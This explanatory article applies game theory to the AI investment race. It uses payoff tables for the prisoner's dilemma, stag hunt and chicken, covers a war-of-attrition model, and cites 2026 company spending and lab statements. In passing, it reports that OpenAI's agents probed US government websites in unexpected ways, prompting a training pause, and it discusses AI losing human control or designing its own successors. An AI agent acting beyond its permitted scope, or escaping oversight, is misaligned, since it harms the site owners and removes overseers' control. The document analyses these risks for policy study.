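# Game-theoretic models of the AI investment race: chicken, war of attrition and when firms stop

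## The games, the players and what it means to stop

The AI investment race is the competition among a handful of companies, and the governments behind them, to build the most capable AI systems. The term "frontier AI" usually covers both these systems and the work of building stronger ones. Most of the money goes into capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) added up company forecasts at the end of October and found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend $720–740 billion on capex in 2026. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers several models of this race: chicken, the war of attrition, the arms race, the contest for a prize, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The models differ on who would stop, when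 and why.

The question arises because many of the people running the race also call it dangerous. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of its rival OpenAI (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). One risk they singled out was AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the frontier, but asked no company to slow down yet. They said no single lab can ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted the remark and called the situation a classic prisoner's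 dilemma. Four months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on superintelligence but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Investors worry instead that the spending will never pay for itself. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results in late October 2026, and its free cash flow (what is left after running costs and investment) was already negative. Amazon reaffirmed its spending plan for the year on the same day, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

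A firm that voices such fears may carry on for several reasons. It may want a joint halt but have no way to get one, or it may be waiting for a rival to run out of money first. It may also prefer the race to any halt on offer, whatever statements its leaders sign. These firms look the same from outside because they all keep spending, and the main task of a game-theoretic model is to distinguish them.

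### The players

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train the models. The large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own the data centres, rent them to developers and have invested in some of those developers. Google belongs to both groups. Unlike a developer, a cloud company can earn rent from whichever developer wins. Chittum reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that demand still exceeded supply, which would be an ordinary commercial reason to build even if there were no race.

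The remaining players are states, above all the United States and China. Some models leave out the firms. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, takes two countries as the only players and assumes that each government guides what its companies do. That assumption has some support. Nolan notes that in the summer of 2026 US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and officials delayed the full release of an OpenAI model.

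But a state and its firms can also move in opposite directions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused training in late September 2026 after its agents, programs that act on their own, had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. It also covers President Trump's statement to reporters that same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead. A model with only two countries as players can't represent this split, and replacing the countries with two firms would leave out the export controls.

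### Three meanings of stopping

A firm can stop by cutting investment, ordering fewer chips and building fewer data centres. It can halt capability growth by training nothing stronger than what it already has. Or it can leave the market and give up frontier AI permanently. People who argue about whether firms "would stop" often switch between these meanings, and evidence for one may not support the others.

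A firm can pause training without planning to cut its investment, as OpenAI did in the autumn. In September it halted its most advanced training for about four weeks, its second pause in three months, and said that it would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards. By 23 October it was training again, with tighter security and no internet access for the models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Two weeks later its chief financial officer said that the data-centre expansion would go ahead despite the midterm elections, which had shifted power in Congress (Reuters, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026).

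Investment can also fall without any firm deciding to stop. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October, and Fitzgerald attributes the cut to outside suppliers delivering capacity late. A cloud company could also abandon its own models but keep building data centres for the remaining developers. Its exit would remove one competitor from the race but might not lower total spending at all.

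"Pacing" refers to limits on capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level come into being in a given jurisdiction. A company under such a rule could still buy as many chips as it liked. The RAND study by Abraham and colleagues uses an even weaker notion. Its cooperative move is a "baseline" pace of development, as opposed to an accelerated one that neglects risk. Either way, one of the two countries is certain to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military value). The study's finding that cooperation is possible therefore means that both sides can build more carefully, but neither stops in any of the three senses.

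### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. It reflects everything the player cares about, which may include profit, safety, prestige and the fate of its rivals. When the outcome depends on chance, the player multiplies each possible outcome's payoff by its probability and adds the results to get an expected payoff.

The simplest model has two players with two moves each. To race is to keep advancing at full speed, and to pause is to halt. Four letters cover everything that can happen to one of the players:

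| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player pauses | R | S |
| Player races | T | P |

By convention, T is the temptation to race while the rival holds back, R is the reward for pausing together, S is the "sucker's payoff" for pausing alone, and P is the punishment both suffer if both race. The rival faces the same table with the roles reversed.

A best reply is the move that earns a player the most against a given move by the rival. A player finds it by reading down a column, comparing R with T if the rival pauses and S with P if the rival races. If the same move is the best reply in both columns, it is a dominant strategy, and the player can choose it without guessing what the rival will do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

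Which game the players are in depends on how the four payoffs rank:

| Game | Ranking | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to racing | Equilibria in definite moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Pause | Race | Both pause, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Pause | One races and the other pauses |
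| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, and Albert Tucker later named it. Two suspects sit in separate rooms. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both betray. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits gets nothing. In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each hopes the other will swerve.

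In the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock, the first and last rows of the table, players behave identically because racing is dominant in both. The games differ only in the ranking of R and P. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would sign a binding agreement to pause if someone could enforce it, while players in deadlock would refuse because they prefer the race. A firm's spending therefore cannot show which of the two games it is in, and its public statements can do so only if they are sincere.

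All the equilibria in the table are pure, meaning that each player picks one move for certain. In a mixed equilibrium each player leaves its move to chance, with the odds set so that the rival gains nothing by preferring either move. Suppose the rival pauses with probability *m*. Pausing then earns *m*R + (1 − *m*)S on average, and racing earns *m*T + (1 − *m*)P. The two are equal when

*m* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

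The stag hunt and chicken each have one mixed equilibrium besides their two pure ones. The prisoner's dilemma and deadlock have none, because no odds can make a player indifferent between a dominant strategy and a worse one. Few people think companies make research decisions at random, so it is more natural to read *m* as the degree of confidence in the rival's pause at which a player would be indifferent between the two moves.

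### One table for AI

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple account of where the payoffs come from, which the rankings leave out. Two players can compete to build the first superintelligent AI. If the winner's system does what it is meant to do, the winner gets W and the loser gets L. With probability q, the winner loses control of its system and everyone gets the disaster payoff D. If neither player builds, both get 0. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

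The post also assumes that the first system to arrive can defeat or prevent every later one, so only the winner's success at controlling its AI matters. It further assumes that the loser loses as much as the winner gains, so L = −W, and that q is the same whether one player races or two.

Take W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, so that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The table shows the result for two values of q:

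| Outcome for the player | Formula | q = 0.05 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone (T) | (1 − q)W + qD | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Pauses alone (S) | (1 − q)L + qD | −1.4 | −2.6 |

When the risk is 5%, a lone racer has a 95% chance of gaining 1 and a 5% chance of losing 9, for an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. That beats the 0 it would get from a joint pause. If the rival is racing, joining in yields −0.45 on average and staying out yields −1.4. Racing is therefore dominant, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players race and get −0.45 on average, though a joint pause would have given them 0.

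At a 20% risk of disaster, the lone racer's payoff is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, which is worse than if neither player raced. A player that expects its rival to pause will therefore pause too. A player that expects its rival to race will still race, because −1.8 is better than −2.6. Staying out would leave it exposed to the same risk of disaster, with no chance of the prize. This makes the game a stag hunt. Putting these payoffs into the formula for *m* gives 0.8/1.8, or 4/9, so each player should pause only if it thinks the other is more than about 44% likely to pause.

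The probability q rises between the two columns, while the players' character and the prize stay the same. That increase alone changes what a rational player should do, and with these payoffs the switch comes at q = 0.1. Disagreements over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma are mostly about q and the size of D relative to W.

That second quantity is at least as open to dispute as the first. The philosophy teacher regards a disaster nine times as bad as victory is good as a conservative assumption, since disaster means the complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. One reader replied under the post that victory might be worth as much as disaster costs, or more, to somebody who expects to decide how the universe's resources are used. The reader added that the head of a company may see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more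 or less for ever. If D is −1 and q stays at 0.2, then T is 0.6, R is 0, P is −0.2 and S is −1. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma again, although the same level of risk gave a stag hunt before.

Two firms could thus agree on the danger and still be playing different games. If one puts D at −1 and the other at −9, the first will race whatever the second does. Knowing this, the second will race too, although it would gladly have paused with a firm that shared its fears.

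The game becomes Deadlock when losing is not a catastrophe. If L is 0, as it might be for a company that merely misses out on a market, and q is 0.01, then T is 0.9, P is about 0.4, R is 0 and S is −0.09. Both players prefer the race to a joint pause, so they have nothing to negotiate. This may describe commercial rivals better than the original assumption, which seems meant for hostile states.

These payoffs never produce a game of chicken, because P − S equals (1 − q)(W − L)/2, which is positive whenever winning is better than losing and disaster is not certain. Racing together therefore always beats pausing alone, and no player has a reason to give way. This follows from the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues make a similar assumption, in which the harm from catastrophe is fixed as soon as one country accelerates, and they acknowledge that the game would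 change if two accelerating countries ran a greater risk than one. Anyone who calls the AI race a game of chicken has to argue for that greater risk, or for some other harm that players suffer only when they race together.

### What a single table leaves out

Both players in the table choose once, at the same time, and the result is final. Real firms choose again every few months, and the table has no cell for a four-week pause like OpenAI's. Repetition can change what is rational. Abraham and colleagues explain that if players repeat a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, they race in every one. Both race in the last round because there are no later rounds to affect, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. With no known end, patient players can keep up a joint pause by threatening to race for ever after the first breach. The arrival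 of AGI would end the game, though, and a threat of later punishment does little to deter a player that expects to win before the punishment begins.

The table also doesn't include spending levels. "Race" covers both a company that spends $20 billion a year and one that spends $200 billion, and the formulas for T and P don't subtract the cost of building. A model like this can be used to study whether firms will halt capability growth, but not whether they are spending too much or whether a firm that stays in the race might sensibly spend half as much.

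Each firm moves without seeing the other's move, yet the model assumes that both know W, L, D and q and agree on them. In the stag hunt above, a firm's best choice depends on whether it believes its rival's chance of pausing is above or below 4/9, but the table doesn't show how it would form that belief. Inspections might raise the firm's estimate, and discovering a secret training run might reduce it to near zero. Firms may also have private information about how close they are to the prize, which the RAND study lists among its model's omissions.

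The players in these games have no budgets, lenders or shareholders, so they can always afford their best reply. In practice, a developer that cannot raise its next round of funding will stop even if racing is its dominant strategy, and a cloud company with large profits from other businesses can keep racing long after a poorer rival has had to quit.

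## Chicken: the claim that one side will give way

In a game of chicken, a player that could afford to continue gives way because it expects the other to keep going and would rather lose than collide. This differs from a race that a poor rival may leave because its money has run out. Writers on AI sometimes use the game's imagery without naming it. Dubach (2026), for example, asked "Who Blinks First?" in *AI Capex Arms Race*, a blog essay about the largest cloud companies.

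Chicken entered political argument through the debate over nuclear weapons. Russell (1959), in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, compared the brinkmanship of the US secretary of state John Foster Dulles to a sport of "youthful degenerates", in which the driver who swerves first earns the other's contempt. Russell complained that when statesmen play, each side admires the courage of its own statesmen and condemns only those of the other side. The economist Thomas Schelling later asked how a player could win.

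Biologists call the same game hawk–dove. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 in their work on animal conflict. Two animals want a resource worth *v*. A hawk fights for it, while a dove gives way to a hawk or shares with another dove. When two hawks meet, one wins *v* and the other loses *h* through injury, so each can expect (*v* − *h*)/2. If *h* is larger than *v*, the payoffs are ranked as in chicken. If *h* is smaller than *v*, fighting is the better move against either opponent, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

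### Two equilibria and a gamble

In chicken, the payoffs are ranked T > R > S > P, so each player's best reply is the opposite of the other's move. In both pure-strategy equilibria, therefore, one player races and the other yields.

In chicken, a joint pause is unstable because either player would abandon it on learning that the other meant to keep it. In a stag hunt, the same news would persuade a player to pause. Inspectors who could prove that a rival had stopped training would therefore help sustain a pause in a stag hunt, but in chicken they would give the other side a reason to go ahead with training.

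In the mixed equilibrium, the formula for *m* gives each player's chance of pausing. The chance of racing, *x*, is the remainder:

*x* = (T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)].

T − R is what a player gains by racing past a rival that pauses, and S − P is what it saves by swerving from one that races. Take T = 10, R = 6, S = 2 and P = −10. Then *x* is 4/16, or 25%, and the two collide 6.25% of the time. If the collision is worse, at P = −34, *x* falls to 4/40:

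| | P = −10 | P = −34 |
|---|---|---|
| Each player races | 25% | 10% |
| Both race | 6.25% | 1% |
| One races, the other pauses | 37.5% | 18% |
| Both pause | 56.25% | 81% |
| Average payoff to each | 5 | 5.6 |

When a collision would do more damage, the players race less often, and the drop is large enough to leave both better off on average. This is the usual argument that terrible weapons prevent war.

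In this formula, each player's odds of racing have to leave the other player indifferent between racing and giving way, so they depend on the other's payoffs. If only one player came to fear the collision more, its own chance of racing would stay at 25% and its rival's would drop to 10%. Hardly anyone expects a more fearful company to keep racing just as often, which is a reason to treat the percentages as an illustration rather than a forecast.

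The payoffs also do not determine which player should yield. Animals often follow a convention in which the owner of a territory fights and the intruder retreats. The reverse convention would be just as stable, and in one species of spider the owner leaves when an intruder arrives.

### Commitment and brinkmanship

Where no convention exists, a player can try to settle who yields by making itself unable to. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must choose between swerving (S) and crashing (P), and swerves. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling called this "the old business of burning bridges". An army with a bridge behind it encourages the enemy to keep advancing, because the army may prefer to retreat. Once the army has burned the bridge, it can't retreat even if it wants to. The advantage goes to whoever leaves the other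 side the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash, a phrase Schelling took from the law of accidents.

Declaring one's resolve is not enough. Schelling wrote of nuclear threats that "just saying so won't do it," because the enemy will expect second thoughts. A player must make retreat impossible or overwhelmingly harmful to itself. The other side must also find out before it chooses, because if both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

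Suppose a firm incurs a penalty *f* if it pauses. Against a rival that races, the firm then gets S − *f* from pausing and P from racing, so the penalty commits it to racing only if *f* is greater than S − P. In the first example, *f* must exceed 12. With a penalty of 5, the firm would still pause, and a well-informed rival would know it. If P were −34, the penalty would have to exceed 36. The worse the outcome when both firms race, the harder it is to make a commitment to race believable. Money already spent doesn't count towards *f*, because the firm has lost it whether it stops or not.

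A player that cannot credibly threaten certain disaster may still threaten a risk of disaster. Brinkmanship means creating a danger that neither side fully controls and letting it grow until one side backs down. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, model the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in this way, as a game of chicken that unfolds over time. The payoffs above roughly indicate how much danger a player would accept. A player sure that its rival would yield unless an accident came first would do better to stand firm than to give way as long as the chance of an accident stayed below (T − S)/(T − P). This threshold is 40% with the milder collision and about 18% with the worse one.

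### Plans, contracts and promises

AI companies announce their spending plans well in advance and have mostly kept to them. In March 2026, Dubach put the 2026 capex of the four largest cloud companies at $610–665 billion. By November, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) put it at more than $720 billion. This spending doesn't show that the announcements were binding, because a firm may carry out a plan it was free to drop. Microsoft, for example, had more demand than it could meet, so it had reason to build even without a rival to deter.

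Rivals learn more when a company keeps spending despite angry investors. Alphabet's shares fell 13% after it reported quarterly capex of $51.4 billion and negative free cash flow, according to *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026). A company that keeps spending after such a fall reveals that it values its place in the race highly, and rivals may adjust their view of its payoffs. Economists call this a costly signal. It is a weaker commitment than a burned bridge because the company can still stop next quarter, and unhappy shareholders are, if anything, a reason to do so.

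Long supply contracts come closest to the kind of commitment Schelling described. Firms must order data centres, power and specialised chips years ahead. In the Chinese-language article *从“囚徒困境”到“反身性”*, Long Yue quotes the analyst Amin Mrini as saying that this delay turns expectations into obligations. A firm that has signed a ten-year electricity contract will lose money if it backs out.

However, the contracts bind the firm only to buying electricity and chips. A company can honour them all and still stop training stronger models, as OpenAI briefly did in the autumn, because it can use the capacity to serve existing customers or rent it to another developer. So the contracts may commit a firm to keep investing without doing much to commit it to keep advancing its models' capabilities. If the feared collision is a loss of control over AI, what matters is whether firms halt capability growth.

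Talk is the weakest of the three. Long reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said even the company's spending guidance of $175–185 billion for 2026 might not be enough, and President Trump has ruled out slowing down. Either man could reverse himself with few consequences, although a president who has promised to stay ahead of China might lose political support.

The heads of the AI labs have said nearly the opposite of what a chicken player should say. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" once one understands the stakes. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis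 Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

A chicken player might well want an outside authority to impose a joint pause. In the first example above, that would be worth 6 to each side, against an average of 5 from the gamble. But admitting fear of a collision before such an authority exists encourages the other driver to keep going. The statements make more sense from players who think their rivals share the fear and would respond by slowing down, or from players who don't expect talk to change anything.

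### What the collision would be

The payoff table built from winning, losing and disaster can turn into chicken only with an extra loss, *k*, that each player suffers when both race. Subtracting *k* from P puts it below S when

*k* > (1 − q)(W − L)/2.

The right-hand side is what a player gains by joining a race already under way. It equals half the difference between the payoffs from winning and losing, multiplied by the chance that the winner keeps control of its system. With W = 1, L = −1 and q = 0.05, the threshold is 0.95, so the extra loss must be almost as large as the value of winning. If *k* is 1.5, P falls from −0.45 to −1.95, below the −1.4 that a player gets by pausing alone. T is still 0.5 and R is still 0, so the game is chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each player races about 48% of the time, and both race about 23% of the time.

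One possible source of *k* is cutting corners. Two developers in a close race may skip tests that either would have done alone. If all of *k* came from a higher risk of disaster, with D still at −9, the risk would have to rise from 5% with one racer to more than 15.6% with two, and *k* = 1.5 would correspond to nearly 22%. A central assumption of *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is that racing raises various risks, because speed leaves less room for careful development and for society to adapt.

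That supports chicken only if the haste comes from having a rival close behind, because chicken requires racing alone to be fairly safe and racing together to be very dangerous. A lone racer might hurry just as much, out of impatience or fear that somebody will join in later. In that case q rises whenever anyone races, and T falls along with P. Once q passes 0.1, a player no longer wants to race when its rival pauses, and the game is no longer chicken. At q = 0.2, an extra loss of 1 from joint racing would make pausing the best reply to either move, so both players would stop without waiting for the other to give way.

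Wasted spending is the other candidate, and here chicken looks more plausible. In the commercial case, where losing costs nothing (L = 0) and q = 0.01, the threshold drops to about 0.5. If two companies each build enough data centres to serve the whole market, and the duplication costs each of them 60% of what the market is worth, T is 0.9, R is 0, S is −0.09 and P is about −0.2. Each firm would like the other to leave. But the gain from racing alone is so large compared with the damage when both race that, in the mixed equilibrium, each firm races about 90% of the time and both race in roughly four cases out of five. One firm giving way is therefore a poor description of what usually happens. And as long as demand exceeds supply, little of the spending is duplication.

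The comparison with nuclear crises has the same problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likens competition among AI developers to the Cuban missile crisis, in which both superpowers went to the brink of nuclear war for a strategic advantage. In both cases, the players accept a shared danger for private gain. But in Cuba one side's retreat could end the danger to both, whereas a laboratory that stops alone is still exposed to whatever its rival builds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explicitly distinguishes the race to AGI from a nuclear standoff, because a player that waits in the race does nothing to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

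*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes global coordination as the remedy. Chicken doesn't strictly require it, because one player swerving is enough to prevent the crash. If no one is safe until everyone stops, and each player would stop if the others did, the game is a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude that the race between states to build superintelligence is a game of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma.

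### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

A race can end with one side pausing and the other racing even if neither is playing chicken. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds this outcome in a model of two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that compete to build artificial superintelligence (ASI). Each state races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1, and if control of an ASI is lost, each state loses C, which may be greater than 1. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the paper, calls this loss a public cost because the uncontrolled system threatens its developer as much as the rival.

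The capability gap, Δ, measures how far the frontrunner is ahead. The winner's advantage, written *a* here, runs from 0 to 1, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *a*. Technological uncertainty, σ, governs how reliably the more capable state wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether ASI can be built, but in their formulas somebody always wins. If both states make the same move, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

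In the model, a state that wins by pausing is certain to keep control, while one that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing it. The 15% is a judgement drawn from surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but in data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. A state that races accepts this risk in exchange for speed. If its rival pauses, racing multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. When σ = 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 4.5.

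"Pausing" here means something like careful development rather than a halt, because a state that pauses can still win. This explains why pausing may appeal to a leader.

Let *z* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same move. A state then pauses in reply to a pause if

C ≥ (*a*/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))*z* − 1,

and in reply to racing if

C ≥ (0.85*a*/0.15)(e^B − 1)*z* − 1.

Both thresholds rise with *z*, so a state that is likely to lose needs a greater fear of disaster before it will pause. With *a* = 1 and σ = 0.1, two equally capable states have thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9. If the frontrunner leads by 0.3, both of its own thresholds fall below zero, while the laggard's rise to about 3.9 and 17.8. The four "worlds" that Roussel and colleagues distinguish follow from these numbers:

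| Cost of lost control (C) | States level | Frontrunner ahead by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption: both race | Subversion: frontrunner pauses, laggard races |
| 3 | Trust: both pause or both race | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony: both pause |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Trust is a stag hunt, and Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma. A smaller winner's advantage or a larger σ lowers the thresholds and makes pausing easier, while a smaller risk raises them and makes it harder. If the risk were 5% instead of 15%, two states level with each other would need C to reach about 2.9, rather than 1.6, before a joint pause could hold.

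In Subversion, one side gives way, as in chicken, but the game has a different structure. At a lead of 0.3, if both states race, the frontrunner wins 95% of the time and the chance of disaster is 15%. If the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, it still wins about 82% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls below 3%. The frontrunner accepts a somewhat lower chance of winning to remove most of the danger, which came from its own haste. The laggard keeps racing, and its chance of winning rises from 5% to 18%.

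Each state is playing a dominant strategy, so neither can gain from making threats. If the frontrunner committed itself to racing, the laggard would have more reason to race, because its threshold for pausing would rise from 3.9 to 17.8. Chicken cannot arise in this model as long as disaster harms the states. It would require the threshold for pausing against a racing state to be lower than the threshold for pausing against a pausing one. That happens only when e^(−B) is above 0.85, and the threshold against a pausing state is then negative.

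The result depends on the race ending once the winner has a safe system. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might still build its own ASI. A frontrunner that expected this would gain much less safety from pausing.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern for firms using a different model. Two firms choose how fast to advance, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm is above a safety threshold that rises steadily with research. In one of the strategies they study, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the threshold and then pauses, while the follower races to catch up. The pause ends when either the threshold or the follower reaches the leader's level, so the leader gives up its lead but keeps its place in the market. The follower's speed adds no danger during the pause because the risk depends only on the most capable system.

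## War of attrition: the claim that the race lasts until a rival is exhausted

In a war of attrition, each player pays to stay in, the last to quit takes the prize, and no one's payments are refunded. The harm builds up year by year, whereas in chicken it comes all at once, when neither player swerves. In this account of the AI race, stopping means leaving the market, and firms keep losing money because each hopes a rival will leave first. A reader commenting in 2026 on an essay about AI profits in the newsletter Silicon Continent wrote that "the war of attrition will continue, but not forever."

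The model comes from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) analysed displays, contests in which two animals threaten each other without fighting until one gives way. Both spend the same amount of time and energy, because the contest ends when the loser leaves.

### How long the war lasts

Suppose two firms each lose *c* a year for as long as both stay in the race, and let *V* be the winner's advantage over the loser, or W − L in the earlier notation. In Maynard Smith's example, two birds want the same territory and the loser breeds somewhere worse, so *V* is the difference in value between the two places.

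If both firms planned to leave after exactly two years, either could win for certain by staying a day longer. A war that both sides fight therefore needs uncertain quitting dates. Let *G*(*t*) be the chance that the rival plans to quit by time *t*, and *g*(*t*) the matching probability density. A firm that plans to stay until *t* can expect

∫₀ᵗ (*V* − *cs*) *g*(*s*) d*s* − *ct*[1 − *G*(*t*)].

The integral covers the cases in which the rival quits first, at some time *s*, and the last term covers those in which the firm itself gives up at *t*. A firm will leave its quitting date to chance only if every date is equally good. The derivative with respect to *t* must then be zero, which gives

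*g*(*t*) / [1 − *G*(*t*)] = *c*/*V*.

The rival's hazard rate, the chance per year that it quits given that it has not quit yet, is *c*/*V*. Staying a little longer costs a firm *c* per year and gives it a *c*/*V* chance per year of winning *V*, so the expected gain equals the cost. If both firms quit at this rate, neither can do better by changing its plan.

Suppose *V* = $600 billion and *c* = $100 billion a year for each firm. The four largest cloud companies now spend more than $100 billion a year each on average, but in this example all of the spending is lost. Each firm quits at a rate of 1/6 per year, so one or the other quits at a rate of 1/3 per year, and the war lasts three years on average. Together the firms spend $200 billion a year, or $600 billion over the expected three years, which equals the value of winning. Each firm has an even chance of winning the $600 billion and expects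 to spend $300 billion, so its expected gain is zero.

The length of the war varies widely around that average. The war has a 37% chance of lasting more than three years and a 13.5% chance of lasting more than six, in which case even the winner spends more than victory is worth.

The expected payoff is zero because leaving on the first day earns nothing and, by the indifference condition, every other plan must be equally good. Maynard Smith pointed out that rational players would rather toss a coin and have the loser retreat at once, which in this example would be worth an expected $300 billion to each. A convention based on who is the owner and who is the intruder can replace the coin toss, even if ownership doesn't affect who would win a long contest.

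Announcing how long one will stay cannot replace such a convention. Maynard Smith argued that if contestants yielded to whoever declared the longer stay, the only rational move would be to declare that one will stay forever.

### Money already spent

The hazard rate *c*/*V* does not depend on past spending. After five years, each firm in the example has spent $500 billion that it cannot recover, but the next year still costs $100 billion and the rival is still as likely to quit as it was at the start. A firm that was indifferent between quitting and continuing on the first day therefore remains indifferent.

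The economist Martin Shubik turned this into a party game in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their own bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes how the bidding can continue after winning stops being profitable. With bids at 95 cents and $1, the lower bidder can quit and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if that bid wins. The other bidder then faces the same choice. Shubik reported that total payments of three to five dollars were "not uncommon".

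A bidder at 95 cents can raise without committing the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing because one has already paid so much, though people often cite the game as an example of it. Taking the lead costs ten more cents, which is worthwhile if the other bidder has at least a 10% chance of giving up. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) describes an equilibrium based on this calculation. Whoever is behind tops the bid with probability 1 − 2δ/*v*, where δ is the smallest allowed raise and *v* is the value of the prize. With 5-cent raises for a dollar, that probability is 90% at every price.

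Ødegaard and Zheng disprove Shubik's conjecture that rational bidders would pay more than a dollar on average. In some equilibria the first bidder gets the dollar for 5 cents, because everyone else expects a ruinous duel if they enter. In others the bidders' combined payments average a dollar. Ødegaard and Zheng therefore suggest that observed escalation may come from a failure to coordinate on one of the cheap equilibria, without any need for a psychological explanation. This probably does not explain everything Shubik saw, because under the 90% rule, once two people have bid 5 and 10 cents, total payments reach $3 in only about one game in twenty.

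A firm that commits the fallacy stays when the rival's chance of quitting no longer justifies another year's losses. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from sound judgement, and a falling hazard rate isn't enough to show that firms are committing the fallacy. Suppose that each firm knows only its own *V*, and that firms with more to gain stay longer. The lowest *V* still in the contest then rises as firms leave. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) derives a symmetric equilibrium in which the hazard rate at any moment is *c* divided by that lowest *V*. With *c* at $100 billion, the hazard rate falls from 1/4 a year when the lowest *V* is $400 billion to 1/8 when it is $800 billion. The remaining firms therefore become less likely to quit as their spending grows, even though none of them takes past losses into account.

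### When one firm is stronger

The war of attrition also has equilibria in which one firm leaves at once. If one firm will never leave, the other's best reply is to leave immediately, which spares the first the expense of carrying out its threat to stay. Either firm can be the one that stays, so a weak firm can drive out a strong one if both expect it to.

A stranger flaw of the mixed equilibrium is that the firm with higher costs is more likely to win. Suppose firm A loses $50 billion a year, firm B loses $100 billion, and winning is worth $600 billion to both. As in chicken, each firm's chance of quitting has to keep its rival indifferent between staying and quitting. A's quitting rate therefore depends on B's costs and is 100/600, or 1/6 a year, while B's depends on A's costs and is 1/12. A quits at twice B's rate, so B wins two times out of three. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the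 Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls the result "quirky".

Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, model a war of attrition with a single equilibrium. Each firm knows its own costs but not its rival's, and the longer the rival survives, the lower the firm believes those costs to be. The single equilibrium relies on assuming some chance that a firm's costs are so low that it would stay forever, whatever its rival did. Such a firm needn't be irrational, since it may make a profit even with a competitor in the market.

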